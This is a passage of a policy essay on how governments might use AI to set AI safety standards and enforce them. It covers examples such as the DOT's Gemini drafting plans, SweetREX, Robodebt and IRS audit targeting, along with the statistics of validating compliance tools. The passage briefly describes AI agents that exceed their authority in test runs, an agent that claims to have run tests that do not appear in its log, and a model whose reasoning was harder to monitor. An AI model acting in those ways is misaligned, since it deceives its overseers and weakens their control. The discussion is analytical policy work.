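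Governments could test private regulators for leniency directly. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials might try to break into drones' software to check the work of a private regulator responsible for drone security. For language models, a government could have a cooperating developer submit a model with a planted fault to every licensed regulator. A regulator that approved the model might have been lenient or merely unskilled, but officials would have grounds to review its licence either way.

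## Using AI to set thresholds and standards

Even in Hadfield and Clark's market, a government would have to decide what the private regulators must achieve. AI can help officials make such decisions, and how much control the officials keep depends on what they ask the AI to do.

| What the AI does | Example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers evidence for a rule | Summarises safety reports or public comments | Weigh the evidence and write the rule |
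| Drafts the rule | Puts an official's decision into legal language | Decide what to require and check the text |
| Proposes a number | Recommends a test score above which a model needs further tests | Accept or reject the number |
| Changes the rule without new human approval | Adjusts that score every month | Notice that it has changed |

Governments already use AI to gather evidence and draft text. There is no confirmed case of a government letting AI change a rule by itself, though an automatically generated test could have that effect without anyone intending it.

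### Governments that draft with AI

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reports that California's legislature became the first in the United States to use AI to draft a resolution in 2023, and that Costa Rica soon used ChatGPT to draft a law on AI. A British government team has built Lex, a tool that searches legislation and drafts explanatory notes for bills. Drafting these notes is a cautious way to start, because they explain a law but are not part of it.

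The US Department of Transportation has more ambitious plans to write federal transport regulations with Google's Gemini, according to a January 2026 report by the investigative news organisation ProPublica. The report drew on department records and interviews with six employees. The department's general counsel wanted to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, and told colleagues that the rules only had to be "good enough".

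At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter typed in a topic and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the federal code, which is the rule itself. A model given only a topic has to choose what the rule requires, whereas an official who has already decided that can delegate the wording and check it afterwards. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that under this plan the models would decide policy instead of supporting the people who do. The department has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left to catch mistakes.

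The plan is better documented than its results. The department didn't respond to ProPublica, and the only reported product was an aviation rule, then still unpublished. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said publicly in July 2026 that AI was speeding up rulemaking, but his example was digesting public comments, not drafting. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also uses AI to analyse comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

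In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, pitched an AI tool called SweetREX to the US housing department. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, the tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each regulation. Lawyers would review the advice and staff would make the final decision. But elimination was the default in the instructions, and anyone who disagreed was asked to write down why, so keeping a rule took more work than abolishing it. A tool that proposed safety thresholds could tilt officials' choices in the same way. It is unclear whether the housing department has changed any rule on SweetREX's advice.

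The campaign group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking (Skerry, 2026). That position is easier to defend when AI would choose a rule's requirements than when it would find duplicates among 50,000 comments.

### Cheaper compliance as an argument for regulation

AI could also change which standards are worth setting, by making them cheaper to meet. O'Keefe and Frazier agree on this, though they usually disagree about how much to regulate AI. California put the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and they cite a study estimating that an average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. They expect AI agents to take over much of the computer work of compliance, including running evaluations, attacking models to find weaknesses, following changes in the law and training staff, so a legislature could demand more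 safety for the same cost.

Some costs would remain. An AI agent can't physically guard a data centre, and no software can shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release. A rule may also require people to do certain tests themselves. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore claim only that AI will lower compliance costs in some cases.

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, goes much further. He predicts that compliance costs will fall so close to zero that most regulations will in effect impose no compliance burden. He goes through the EU AI Act and argues that AI can at least partly automate every duty that critics call burdensome, since most of them involve reading, summarising or writing. If he is right, people could no longer object that a law costs too much to comply with, though they could still object that it is unwise.

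This claim is narrower than it sounds, because Ohm doesn't count the changes a law requires in a company's conduct or the design of its systems. Suppose a safety law leads a developer to spend $2 million a year on paperwork and $8 million on securing its servers and making its models safer. If AI did all the paperwork for free, the developer would still spend the $8 million.

Ohm also accepts that AI can't fully automate compliance with a rule that requires a board to review a decision or a company to consult the public. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the costs that remain after automation to be larger than he does. They also point out that compliance costs haven't reached zero yet, so legislators still have to decide whether to regulate now or wait.

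Ohm answers doubts about AI's reliability by arguing that an AI too error-prone for routine compliance work surely needs regulation. That unreliability may be a good reason to regulate, but it wouldn't make regulation cheap. His warning about complexity is more useful to officials who set standards. If companies can cheaply comply with any rule, governments may start to write rules that no person can understand without AI.

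### Rules that wait for the tools

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can automate compliance cheaply and accurately. Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports certain model weights without authorisation. It covers models that take more than $10 million of computing to train and that could help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. To be covered, a model must either raise that person's chance of success by 50% or halve the cost, compared with using the internet alone.

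The law would take effect one month after the US secretary of commerce determined that an automated system existed that:

- can decide whether the law covers a given model;
- has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of at most 1% each;
- is available to every regulated company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produces a clear summary of its analysis for people to review.

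The numbers are only illustrations, which legislators could change.

Existing laws mostly limit costs by exempting smaller developers, for instance those below a computing power threshold. A trigger would limit the cost for every company the law covers. It could also help settle a political dispute, because supporters of regulation would accept a delay and opponents would commit to the law in advance. Companies that build compliance tools would know a market was coming.

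O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) warn in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* that a law triggered only once AI tools can automate compliance could take effect too late if dangerous abilities arrive first. They add that AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk, at least where the risk grows with general ability. This is not very convincing for their own example, a model that helps a beginner to engineer a pathogen. Finding out whether a model can do this takes slow evaluations by human experts, and a compliance tool's makers need those results to check its answers, so a model could become dangerous before the makers have the data.

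The same article concedes that the sample text does not require the secretary to make a determination, so an administration hostile to regulation could delay the law. Large developers may also be best placed to build the tool, but they have a reason not to finish it, because doing so would bring the law into effect against them. A legislature could set a date on which the law takes effect even without the tool, and require manual evaluations from the largest developers until the tool is ready. This would remove those developers' protection against high costs, but they are the ones best able to afford them.

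The price limit may also restrict how thorough the tool can be. METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack cost roughly $300 per transcript, so $10,000 would pay for about 33 at that rate. A routine test should cost less per transcript, but a search for a rare ability may need thousands of transcripts. The tool itself could also be dangerous. O'Keefe and Frazier note that someone could use its verdicts to train a model to engineer pathogens. That risk is hard to reconcile with selling the tool to every regulated company.

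### How to prove a 1% error rate

The sample text doesn't specify how certain the secretary has to be about the error rates. Suppose the secretary wants 95% confidence that the tool misses at most 1% of dangerous models. A tool that misses exactly 1% has a 0.99^n chance of catching all of n independent cases. The test must be long enough that such a tool would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

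0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tool therefore has to catch all of 299 known dangerous models. A test that allowed one miss would need 473 models, and one that allowed two would need 628. Smaller tests prove much less, even with a perfect result:

| Dangerous models tested, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
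| 299 | 1.0% |

Good tools would also often fail the test. A tool that misses 0.5% of dangerous models, half of what the law allows, would catch all 299 only 22% of the time. One that misses 0.1% would still fail about a quarter of the time. If the secretary accepted 80% confidence, 161 models would be enough. Legislators should choose the level of confidence themselves, because it affects the outcome as much as the 1% limit does.

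Nobody has 299 models that are known to give beginners this much help, and creating them would be reckless. Each one would also need a human evaluation to establish that it was dangerous, which is the work the tool should replace. The secretary would also need 299 harmless models to check the false positive rate. Those are easier to find, but most would be too weak in biology to make the test difficult.

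The secretary would have to use substitutes, such as ordinary models that researchers have trained to have a dangerous ability. Testing the tool on them would show whether it detects planted abilities, but not whether it detects abilities that emerge from normal training. In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault.

Another option is to replace the pathogen with a harmless microbe that is about as hard to engineer. Many more models could probably help with that task, and a laboratory could safely check the results. If the tool predicted those results well, that would be good evidence that it can measure how much a model helps with practical biology. Someone would still have to show that help with the harmless task predicts help with the dangerous one.

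The cases must also be independent. Suppose researchers make 30 variants of each of ten models, and the tool's errors on variants of the same model have a correlation of 0.5. Under the correction for repeated test runs, the 300 variants are divided by 1 + 29 × 0.5, making them equivalent to about 19 independent cases. Even a tool that caught all 300 could still be missing one dangerous model in seven.

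Even if a regulator had 299 real cases, they would all be past models, and a newer model might be better at hiding what it can do. The sample text doesn't provide for suspending the law if the tool stops working. The pathogen law's trigger might therefore never take effect, or it might take effect based on poor substitutes for real cases. A trigger makes more sense for a duty with plenty of known cases, such as including certain items in a model's documentation. A regulator could collect 299 deficient documents fairly easily, and delaying such a rule would do less harm.

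### Rewards for using an approved tool

Once a regulator can identify reliable tools, it could also reward companies that use them. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that the regulator might inspect such companies less often, or presume in enforcement that they had complied unless it could show otherwise. They also suggest that a law could treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence lawsuits. A company that misled or manipulated the tool would lose its protection. O'Keefe and Frazier would prefer the regulator to approve a type of tool only when several vendors offer it, so that competition keeps prices down.

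These rewards differ in how easily a regulator could correct a mistake. If an approved tool turned out to be faulty, officials could resume inspections within weeks. They could also rebut a presumption if they had evidence, but fewer inspections would make that evidence harder to find. Conclusive evidence of reasonable care seems too generous, because people harmed by a breach the tool missed could not sue for negligence.

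A presumption of compliance can also spread a single error across an industry. If 20 developers use the same tool and it misses one kind of breach, the regulator will presume that all 20 comply. Random inspections of developers covered by the presumption would help find such errors. Approval should also apply only to the version the regulator tested, since an update could change what the tool accepts.

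### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in US administrative law, the law on what government agencies may decide and how. Agencies often know more than the legislature that created them, and they may come to pursue different aims. A regulator that uses AI faces a similar problem. Caputo draws five lessons:

- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its choices, and AI should get equally clear and limited instructions.
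- Some matters may have to stay with people, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, unless people closely instruct and supervise the AI.
- Agencies must give their true reasons and consider all the evidence, which a court can check even if it can't judge the decision itself. AI should have to do the same.
- People affected by a rule should be able to comment on it, and AI that makes rules should have to address their comments.
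- It can be sensible to rely on another body's expertise, and AI may eventually help to govern better than people can alone.

Caputo applies this to the threshold at which a model needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. His example is about risk managers and cites a developer's own safety policy, but a regulator could work the same way. AI would do the research and propose a number, and an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. This is compatible with his caution about critical thresholds if the number is only used to decide which models get more tests, but not if it is used to decide how much danger the public has to accept.

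Suppose a regulator wants full biological tests for every model that scores above a certain cut-off on a cheap screening test. The AI studies 200 earlier models, ten of which proved dangerous in full tests:

| Cut-off | Models that need full tests | Dangerous models that avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 60 | 25 | 3 |

If the regulator asks only for a "reasonable" threshold, the AI has to decide whether finding one more dangerous model is worth 40 more full tests. If the regulator instead asks it to catch every known dangerous model with as few full tests as possible, the answer is clearly a threshold of 40. The official should still see all three rows, because someone who sees only a recommendation of 50 can't tell what the tradeoff is. The AI should also point out that a threshold that catches all ten known dangerous models could still miss a quarter of future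 ones.

The recommendation may depend on which AI the regulator uses. AEI, an American think tank, had three models estimate how many hours complying with a proposed US reporting rule for AI developers would take in the first year. ChatGPT's estimate was 280, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140, while the official estimate was 333. AEI concluded from its wider comparison that official estimates are too low. But the fourfold spread between the models also suggests that no single model's estimate is very reliable.

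Developers and biologists could then comment on the proposed threshold, perhaps to point out that the screening test leaves out an important skill. AI could sort the comments, but claims about the time saved need checking. DOGE estimated that the AI tool SweetREX would cut the review of more than 100,000 comments from about 36 hours to 2.4, FedScoop reports. Even in 36 hours, one person would have only about 1.3 seconds to read each comment. A former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect".

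### Who answers for the number?

A court can demand an explanation from an agency, and a legislature can question its officials or cut its budget. An AI system has no job or budget to lose, and the reasons it writes for a threshold may not be what produced the number. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn more about an AI's reasons than courts ever learn about an agency's, by studying the model's internal workings or reading its chain of thought. That may happen, but OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, so a regulator can't count on it.

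Contracts can also make it hard for regulators to use AI in setting standards. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, argues that US agencies that buy a model under the rules for commercial products generally can't compel disclosure of its training data or audit logs. It concludes that agencies can't buy models this way and still meet their legal duties when they make rules.

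An AI system is easier to examine than an agency in one respect, because an official can change one fact, such as a developer's name, and rerun the analysis hundreds of times to see whether the threshold changes.

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York addressed who is responsible when officials adopt an AI's output. DOGE had cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants. Its staff had asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and had adopted the answers. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) explains that the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's output, but the court treated the classifications as the government's own. The case concerned grants and constitutional rights, so it doesn't settle how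 courts will treat thresholds set with AI. Still, an official who adopted an AI's number would probably find it hard to blame the software.

Ascher concludes that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. This conflicts with part of Caputo's comparison. Congress can delegate a question it doesn't fully understand because the agency's officials will answer for the result. An official who delegates a question to AI needs to understand the evidence, because the AI can't answer for the result. An expert could check the table of cut-offs in a day, but an official would find it much harder to defend a threshold derived from a million simulated attacks that nobody could follow, even if it were more accurate.

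### When the limit stays the same but the test changes

Laws can contain numbers that change without a new vote. SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have adjusted its $100 million cost threshold for inflation. Legislators approved that method in advance, and any company could have calculated the new threshold. But when an AI system keeps rewriting a test, the standard can change in ways that nobody approved or could have predicted.

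Suppose a law bars the release of any agent that exceeds its authority in more than 4% of test runs, and an auditor model writes new scenarios every month. An agent exceeds its authority in 1% of routine scenarios and 5% of scenarios that put it under pressure. In January, half the scenarios apply pressure, so the agent scores 3% and passes. The auditor then writes more of the scenarios that expose faults, and by June 90% of them apply pressure. The same agent now scores 4.6% and fails. The new mix of scenarios has made the standard stricter, although the legal limit is still 4% and no official decided to tighten it.

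The standard can also become looser. If a filter removes scenarios that look unrealistic and only 10% of the rest apply pressure, the agent scores 1.4%. Changing the judge model could shift the score too, as could changing the auditor's reference material, which shifted scores in the Petri experiments.

Regulators have good reason to renew their tests, since developers can train models to pass an old one. A regulator could detect when a new version is harder by keeping an open-weight model unchanged and testing it on every version. If that model's failure rate rose from 3% to 4.6%, the cause would have to be either the test or chance. Chance could just about explain a rise of that size with 1,000 independent runs of each version, so 2,000 would be safer. If the test had become harder, officials could restore the old mix of scenarios, or openly adopt the stricter standard and give developers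 notice. They would need several such models and would have to replace them over time, because old models eventually become too weak for new tasks.

Officials can't approve every small revision. Caputo suggests requiring human approval for very large shifts when AI allocates a company's safety testing, and a regulator could adopt the same rule for its tests. But small changes add up. Ten successive 5% increases raise a score by 63%, so the regulator should compare each new version of a test with the last one a person approved, rather than with the previous version.

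## From an automated finding to an enforcement decision

When a model fails a test or a monitor flags an agent's log, officials have to decide how to respond. They could move the developer up an inspection list, which costs it almost nothing, or order its model off the market, which could cost it billions. Evidence that easily justifies an inspection may be far too weak to justify a ban.

### Six consequences and the evidence they need

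| Consequence | Evidence it calls for | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Higher place in the inspection queue | A flag from a tool with known error rates | Approve the ranking rule and check some developers it ranks low |
| Request for information | A specific gap or contradiction | Read the passage and sign the request |
| Full evaluation | A finding that recurs, or an answer that leaves the doubt open | Decide what to test and why documents aren't enough |
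| Corrective order | A confirmed breach, or strong evidence of a serious risk | Read the original evidence, hear the developer, write the reasons |
| Fine | Proof of a breach and of the developer's fault | Judge the fault and set the amount |
| Withdrawal from the market | A confirmed danger that milder measures wouldn't remove | Weigh the danger against the effect on users, at senior level |

The European Commission's powers over developers follow roughly this order, though the AI Act doesn't grade the evidence so finely.

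One way to set the level of evidence is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the developer is in breach, C the harm from acting against a compliant developer, and B the harm avoided by acting against one in breach. On average, acting does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose looking at a compliant developer's files wastes 1 unit of time and trouble, and looking early at a real breach saves 19. Officials should then look whenever p, the probability of a breach, is above 5%. If a wrongful corrective order does as much harm as a justified one prevents, they should issue an order only when p is above 50%. A single flag will seldom raise p that high, because most flags are false when breaches are rare.

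People still have to choose the values of B and C. The formula also doesn't suit fines, because a fine is a punishment, and a regulator needs proof of a breach before imposing one, however useful the deterrent might be.

In an emergency, officials may need to act before anyone has confirmed a finding. If there is a 10% chance that a model gives beginners working instructions for a pathogen, officials could reasonably halt access for two weeks while they investigate, because the potential harm is enormous and they can lift the halt. The same evidence wouldn't justify a fine, and a fine can wait. A temporary halt should expire unless a person confirms the finding.

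### Tools that choose whom to inspect

Regulators in fields other than AI mostly use automated tools for the mildest consequence in the table. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, describes several American examples. The Securities and Exchange Commission has one tool that uses past cases of misconduct to look for suspicious company filings, and another that looks for insider trading by comparing the behaviour of traders who made money with that of traders who lost it.

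The Environmental Protection Agency reports the clearest gain. In a trial with the University of Chicago, it used a model to choose which facilities to inspect under a federal waste law, and detection of violations improved by 47%. If that is a relative gain in the success rate, inspectors who used to find violations at 20 of every 100 sites would now find them at about 29. Each of the other 71 inspections would take an inspector a day and inconvenience the owner without finding a violation. That error rate is tolerable when choosing sites to inspect but would be unacceptable when imposing fines.

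The OECD reports less precise results from Italy. In Trento, the agency that pays farm subsidies used an algorithm to help revise its criteria for choosing which land to inspect. The OECD calls the new criteria significantly more effective but gives no figure. In Lazio, people labelled 5,000 TripAdvisor restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned hygiene problems or food poisoning, and a model trained on these labels reached a performance of 81% to 83%. If few reviews mention such problems, a model with that score could still raise many false alarms or miss many of the relevant reviews.

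Israel has gone further by automating part of a decision. More than 23,000 nonprofit organisations a year need a certificate of proper management from the state. Since 2024, an AI system has checked their documents and flagged signs of corruption or mismanagement, and supervisors concentrate on the flagged cases. The average response time fell from 45 days to one hour, but the OECD doesn't report how many badly run organisations now get a certificate.

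These agencies have thousands of similar cases to learn from, while an AI regulator oversees a few dozen companies and has hardly any completed cases. Karanicolas also warns that a tool trained on past enforcement may be poor at detecting new kinds of wrongdoing.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed it had overpaid. The scheme relied on simple division, so an opaque model did not cause its failure.

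The tax office recorded how much each employer had paid a person over a period, often a whole financial year, but welfare payments depended on the person's income in each fortnight. Robodebt divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the next 13, declaring no income. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights and attributes $1,000 to each, including those when she had no work. It then calculates a debt that she does not owe, even though her declarations and her employer's figure are both correct.

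The welfare department had compared the same records for years without causing a disaster. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the public inquiry's report on the scheme, compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files with mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide detailed pay records.

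Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the checking. It gave people an income figure and left them to disprove it, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If they didn't respond or couldn't explain the difference, the system raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. The department left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to reply online. In terms of the table above, Robodebt imposed sanctions based on a signal that was only good enough to place a case in the queue.

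The department also used this weaker procedure on less suspicious cases. It planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most suspicious files from each year, and the Commission thought those reviews had probably recovered most of the money. A regulator that extends a tool from the top of a ranked list to the whole list should expect a larger share of its findings to be wrong.

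In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. It could therefore have predicted that most would not respond, because they had moved, hadn't understood the letter or thought the matter was long closed. Without properly evaluating the trials, the department went from testing the scheme on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By late January 2017, 99,404 people in the online scheme, or 76%, had debts based on averaging. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts.

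Government lawyers warned officials at the start, in 2014, that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. A tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases, but the government kept using it.

The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Australian Federal Court's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It collected about A$751 million of this. The judge also refers to many documented deaths connected with the scheme. In June 2026 he approved A$475 million in compensation, after an earlier settlement of about A$112 million.

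A better formula would have prevented many of the false debts. The tribunal's decisions would also have exposed the problem if anyone had used them to measure the system's accuracy. An AI regulator could set in advance the number of successful challenges after which a tool must stop producing findings, and name the official who has to stop it.

### What the tax office chose to look for

A tool that only selects whom to inspect can still do harm. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied 148 million American tax returns and about 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. They estimate that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS doesn't use race to select audits. It doesn't record race either, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods.

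The gap was largest among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. To find the cause, the researchers simulated different ways of choosing the same number of claimants. In one simulation they looked for people who had claimed too much in tax credits, and in another they looked for the largest total underpayment, including tax on income people had failed to report.

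| How the IRS chooses claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the prediction target from excess credits to total underpayment reversed the disparity. The credits often depend on having children at home, and Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the complicated rules about which children count. The largest total underpayments mostly came from people hiding business income, who were disproportionately not Black. The details of the real selection method are confidential, but its results closely resemble those of the simulation that predicted excess credits.

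The IRS's choice of target also cost it money. Returns with the highest actual total underpayment were short by $22,578 on average, compared with $9,595 for those with the highest actual excess credits. But auditing business income costs more than checking by post whether a child lives with the taxpayer, so the IRS, which was short of staff, had a practical reason for its choice.

Elzayn and colleagues could run these simulations only because the IRS also audits some people at random. Ordinary audits reveal errors only in the returns the IRS has already selected, so they don't show what the selection method misses.

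### Which lessons apply to AI developers

The choice of target matters just as much in AI regulation. A tool that ranks developers by the number of documents missing from their files will mostly send officials to small companies with few lawyers, while one that ranks them by the harm their models could do will send officials to the few companies with the most capable models. Software can count missing documents far more easily than it can estimate harm, so regulators face the same temptation as the IRS to target what is easy to measure.

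An unfair ranking would also be harder to detect. With millions of tax returns, researchers can measure a difference between groups precisely, but with 30 developers, a difference between, say, American and Chinese companies could easily be due to chance. Officials can instead rank the same developers by several targets and see whose positions change. They can also choose a few models and claims at random for a thorough check, regardless of how the tool ranks them.

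The reversed burden of proof is only partly comparable. In its summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia stressed the "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the government and the benefit claimants it pursued. A large AI developer, by contrast, has excellent lawyers and knows far more about its model than the regulator does. It's fair to make such a company produce its test records and to penalise it for ignoring a letter, but it would be wrong to treat a gap in those records as proof that the tests never took place. Small developers and volunteers who release open models are closer to the claimants' position, and need more time and help.

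Robodebt also lasted partly because each debt was too small to be worth a lawsuit. A leading developer would challenge the first doubtful order it received, so an error would probably be found sooner. But a regulator facing such opponents might become too timid to act on a sound finding.

An AI regulator also could not cite a large caseload as a reason to skip human review. The Australian department wanted to process hundreds of thousands of cases with as little human work as possible, but an office that supervises a few dozen companies may issue only a handful of serious orders a year, and a person can study the evidence for every one.

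### What a developer can demand before a sanction

Article 94 of the AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in urgent cases it may hear the developer afterwards. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives developers the right to see their own file, within the limits of confidentiality, and requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions.

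A judge model's score would be a poor reason for an enforcement decision, because a statement like "the model scored 7.2 for deception" gives the developer nothing specific to answer. A better reason would be a claim that the developer can check, such as "the agent told the user that it had run the tests, but the log contains no test". Officials can use the judge model to find the relevant passage, but they should write the reason from the log.

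Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A test may establish that an agent exceeded its authority in 6% of runs, but not whether the developer knew or should have known about the problem when it released the model. Evidence of what the developer knew is in risk assessments, emails and meeting minutes. AI could help search them, but officials would have to judge what they prove.

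The right to see the file should cover the transcripts, the instructions given to the auditor and judge models, the exact version of each model, and any corrections by staff. None of these provisions expressly entitles a developer to rerun the test. A regulator should still allow it, because a developer can't properly answer a finding from a test it can't examine. If the scenarios are secret, an independent expert could rerun the test under a duty of confidentiality, or the regulator could disclose the scenarios to the developer and then stop using them.

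The regulator and the developer should agree beforehand on how to interpret a rerun. Suppose the legal limit is 4%, the regulator finds 60 violations in 1,000 independent runs, and the rerun finds 45. The drop from 6% to 4.5% could easily be due to chance. Together, the two tests give 105 violations in 2,000 runs, or 5.25%, with a 95% interval from about 4.3% to 6.2%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the finding stands. If the true rate were 4.5%, a single test of 1,000 runs would still show 4% or less about a quarter of the time. A developer that could rerun the test ten times and submit the best result would almost certainly pass.

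The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to a review, and that departments explain in plain language how the process works. It also went beyond rights in individual cases, recommending that departments make their rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. An AI regulator could at least publish its scoring rules and error rates.

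### Is automated enforcement lawful?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that agencies can use machine learning even for some of their own decisions without violating the main principles of US administrative law. An algorithm needs a precisely stated objective, so officials who set one give it clearer instructions than the law usually requires of Congress when it delegates power to an agency.

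For due process (fair procedure before the state takes something from a person), they rely on the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. A court weighs the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far further safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. This test may favour an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials do.

Danielle Citron raised the opposing worry in *Technological Due Process* (2008). The law has separate safeguards for making rules, such as public comment, and for applying them, such as hearings. Software can bypass both, because a programmer translating a policy into code may change the rule without anyone noticing, and the program then applies the changed rule to everyone. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into a benefits system. Robodebt also fits her account well, since income averaging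 in effect replaced the legal test of actual fortnightly income.

It would also have failed Coglianese and Lehr's test, because the risk of a mistake was high and a phone call to the employer would often have prevented one. The two sides therefore agree about bad systems more than they seem to, and disagree mainly about whether a good one would be acceptable. That disagreement doesn't yet matter for AI safety tests, because *Mathews* requires an estimate of how often the procedure goes wrong, and nobody has reliable error rates for tools such as Petri on real faults.

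In 2021, Ryan Calo and Citron raised an objection that accuracy doesn't answer, because it concerns the legitimacy of the agency itself. Legislatures give agencies power because their staff have expertise and can use judgement. As Karanicolas summarises their argument, if contractors' tools do the enforcing, Congress might as well abolish the agency and hire the contractors directly. This objection is especially awkward for an AI regulator, whose contractor could be one of the companies it supervises. It is much weaker if officials set the objective, can explain the result and regularly reject the tool's advice.

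Karanicolas adds that US courts can overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious", which is a serious risk for officials who can't explain their tool's output. Karanicolas also notes that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer owe significant deference to an agency's reading of the law. They would be unlikely to defer more to an AI system's reading.

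### Does a human reviewer help?

The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each finding. Karanicolas considers this unsatisfactory because people tend to defer to automated recommendations and because many enforcement questions have no single right answer to check a recommendation against.

In an experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. People without the aid did better. An official at a regulator could make the same mistakes, overlooking a breach because the tool didn't flag it or approving a false finding without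 checking the log.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people followed advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made them cautious.

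These results mean only that officials may defer to software no more than to a colleague. They may still review automated advice poorly. The results also suggest that reviewers' expectations affect how they judge a finding. An official who already distrusts a developer may accept a weak finding against it and look much harder at one against a company with a good reputation.

Several designs could make deference less likely:

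- The reviewer reads the transcript and reaches a view before seeing the tool's verdict.
- The reviewer has to cite the evidence for the finding in writing. Citron similarly proposed that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision.
- A second official argues the developer's side.
- Managers plant false findings among the real ones and count how many the reviewers approve.

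Planted false findings are particularly useful because they measure whether reviewers catch errors. If a reviewer approves nine out of ten of them, her approval of other findings is very little evidence that they are correct. Officials can also test whether reviewers catch breaches the tool missed, by planting records that contain a breach but that the tool has marked as clean.

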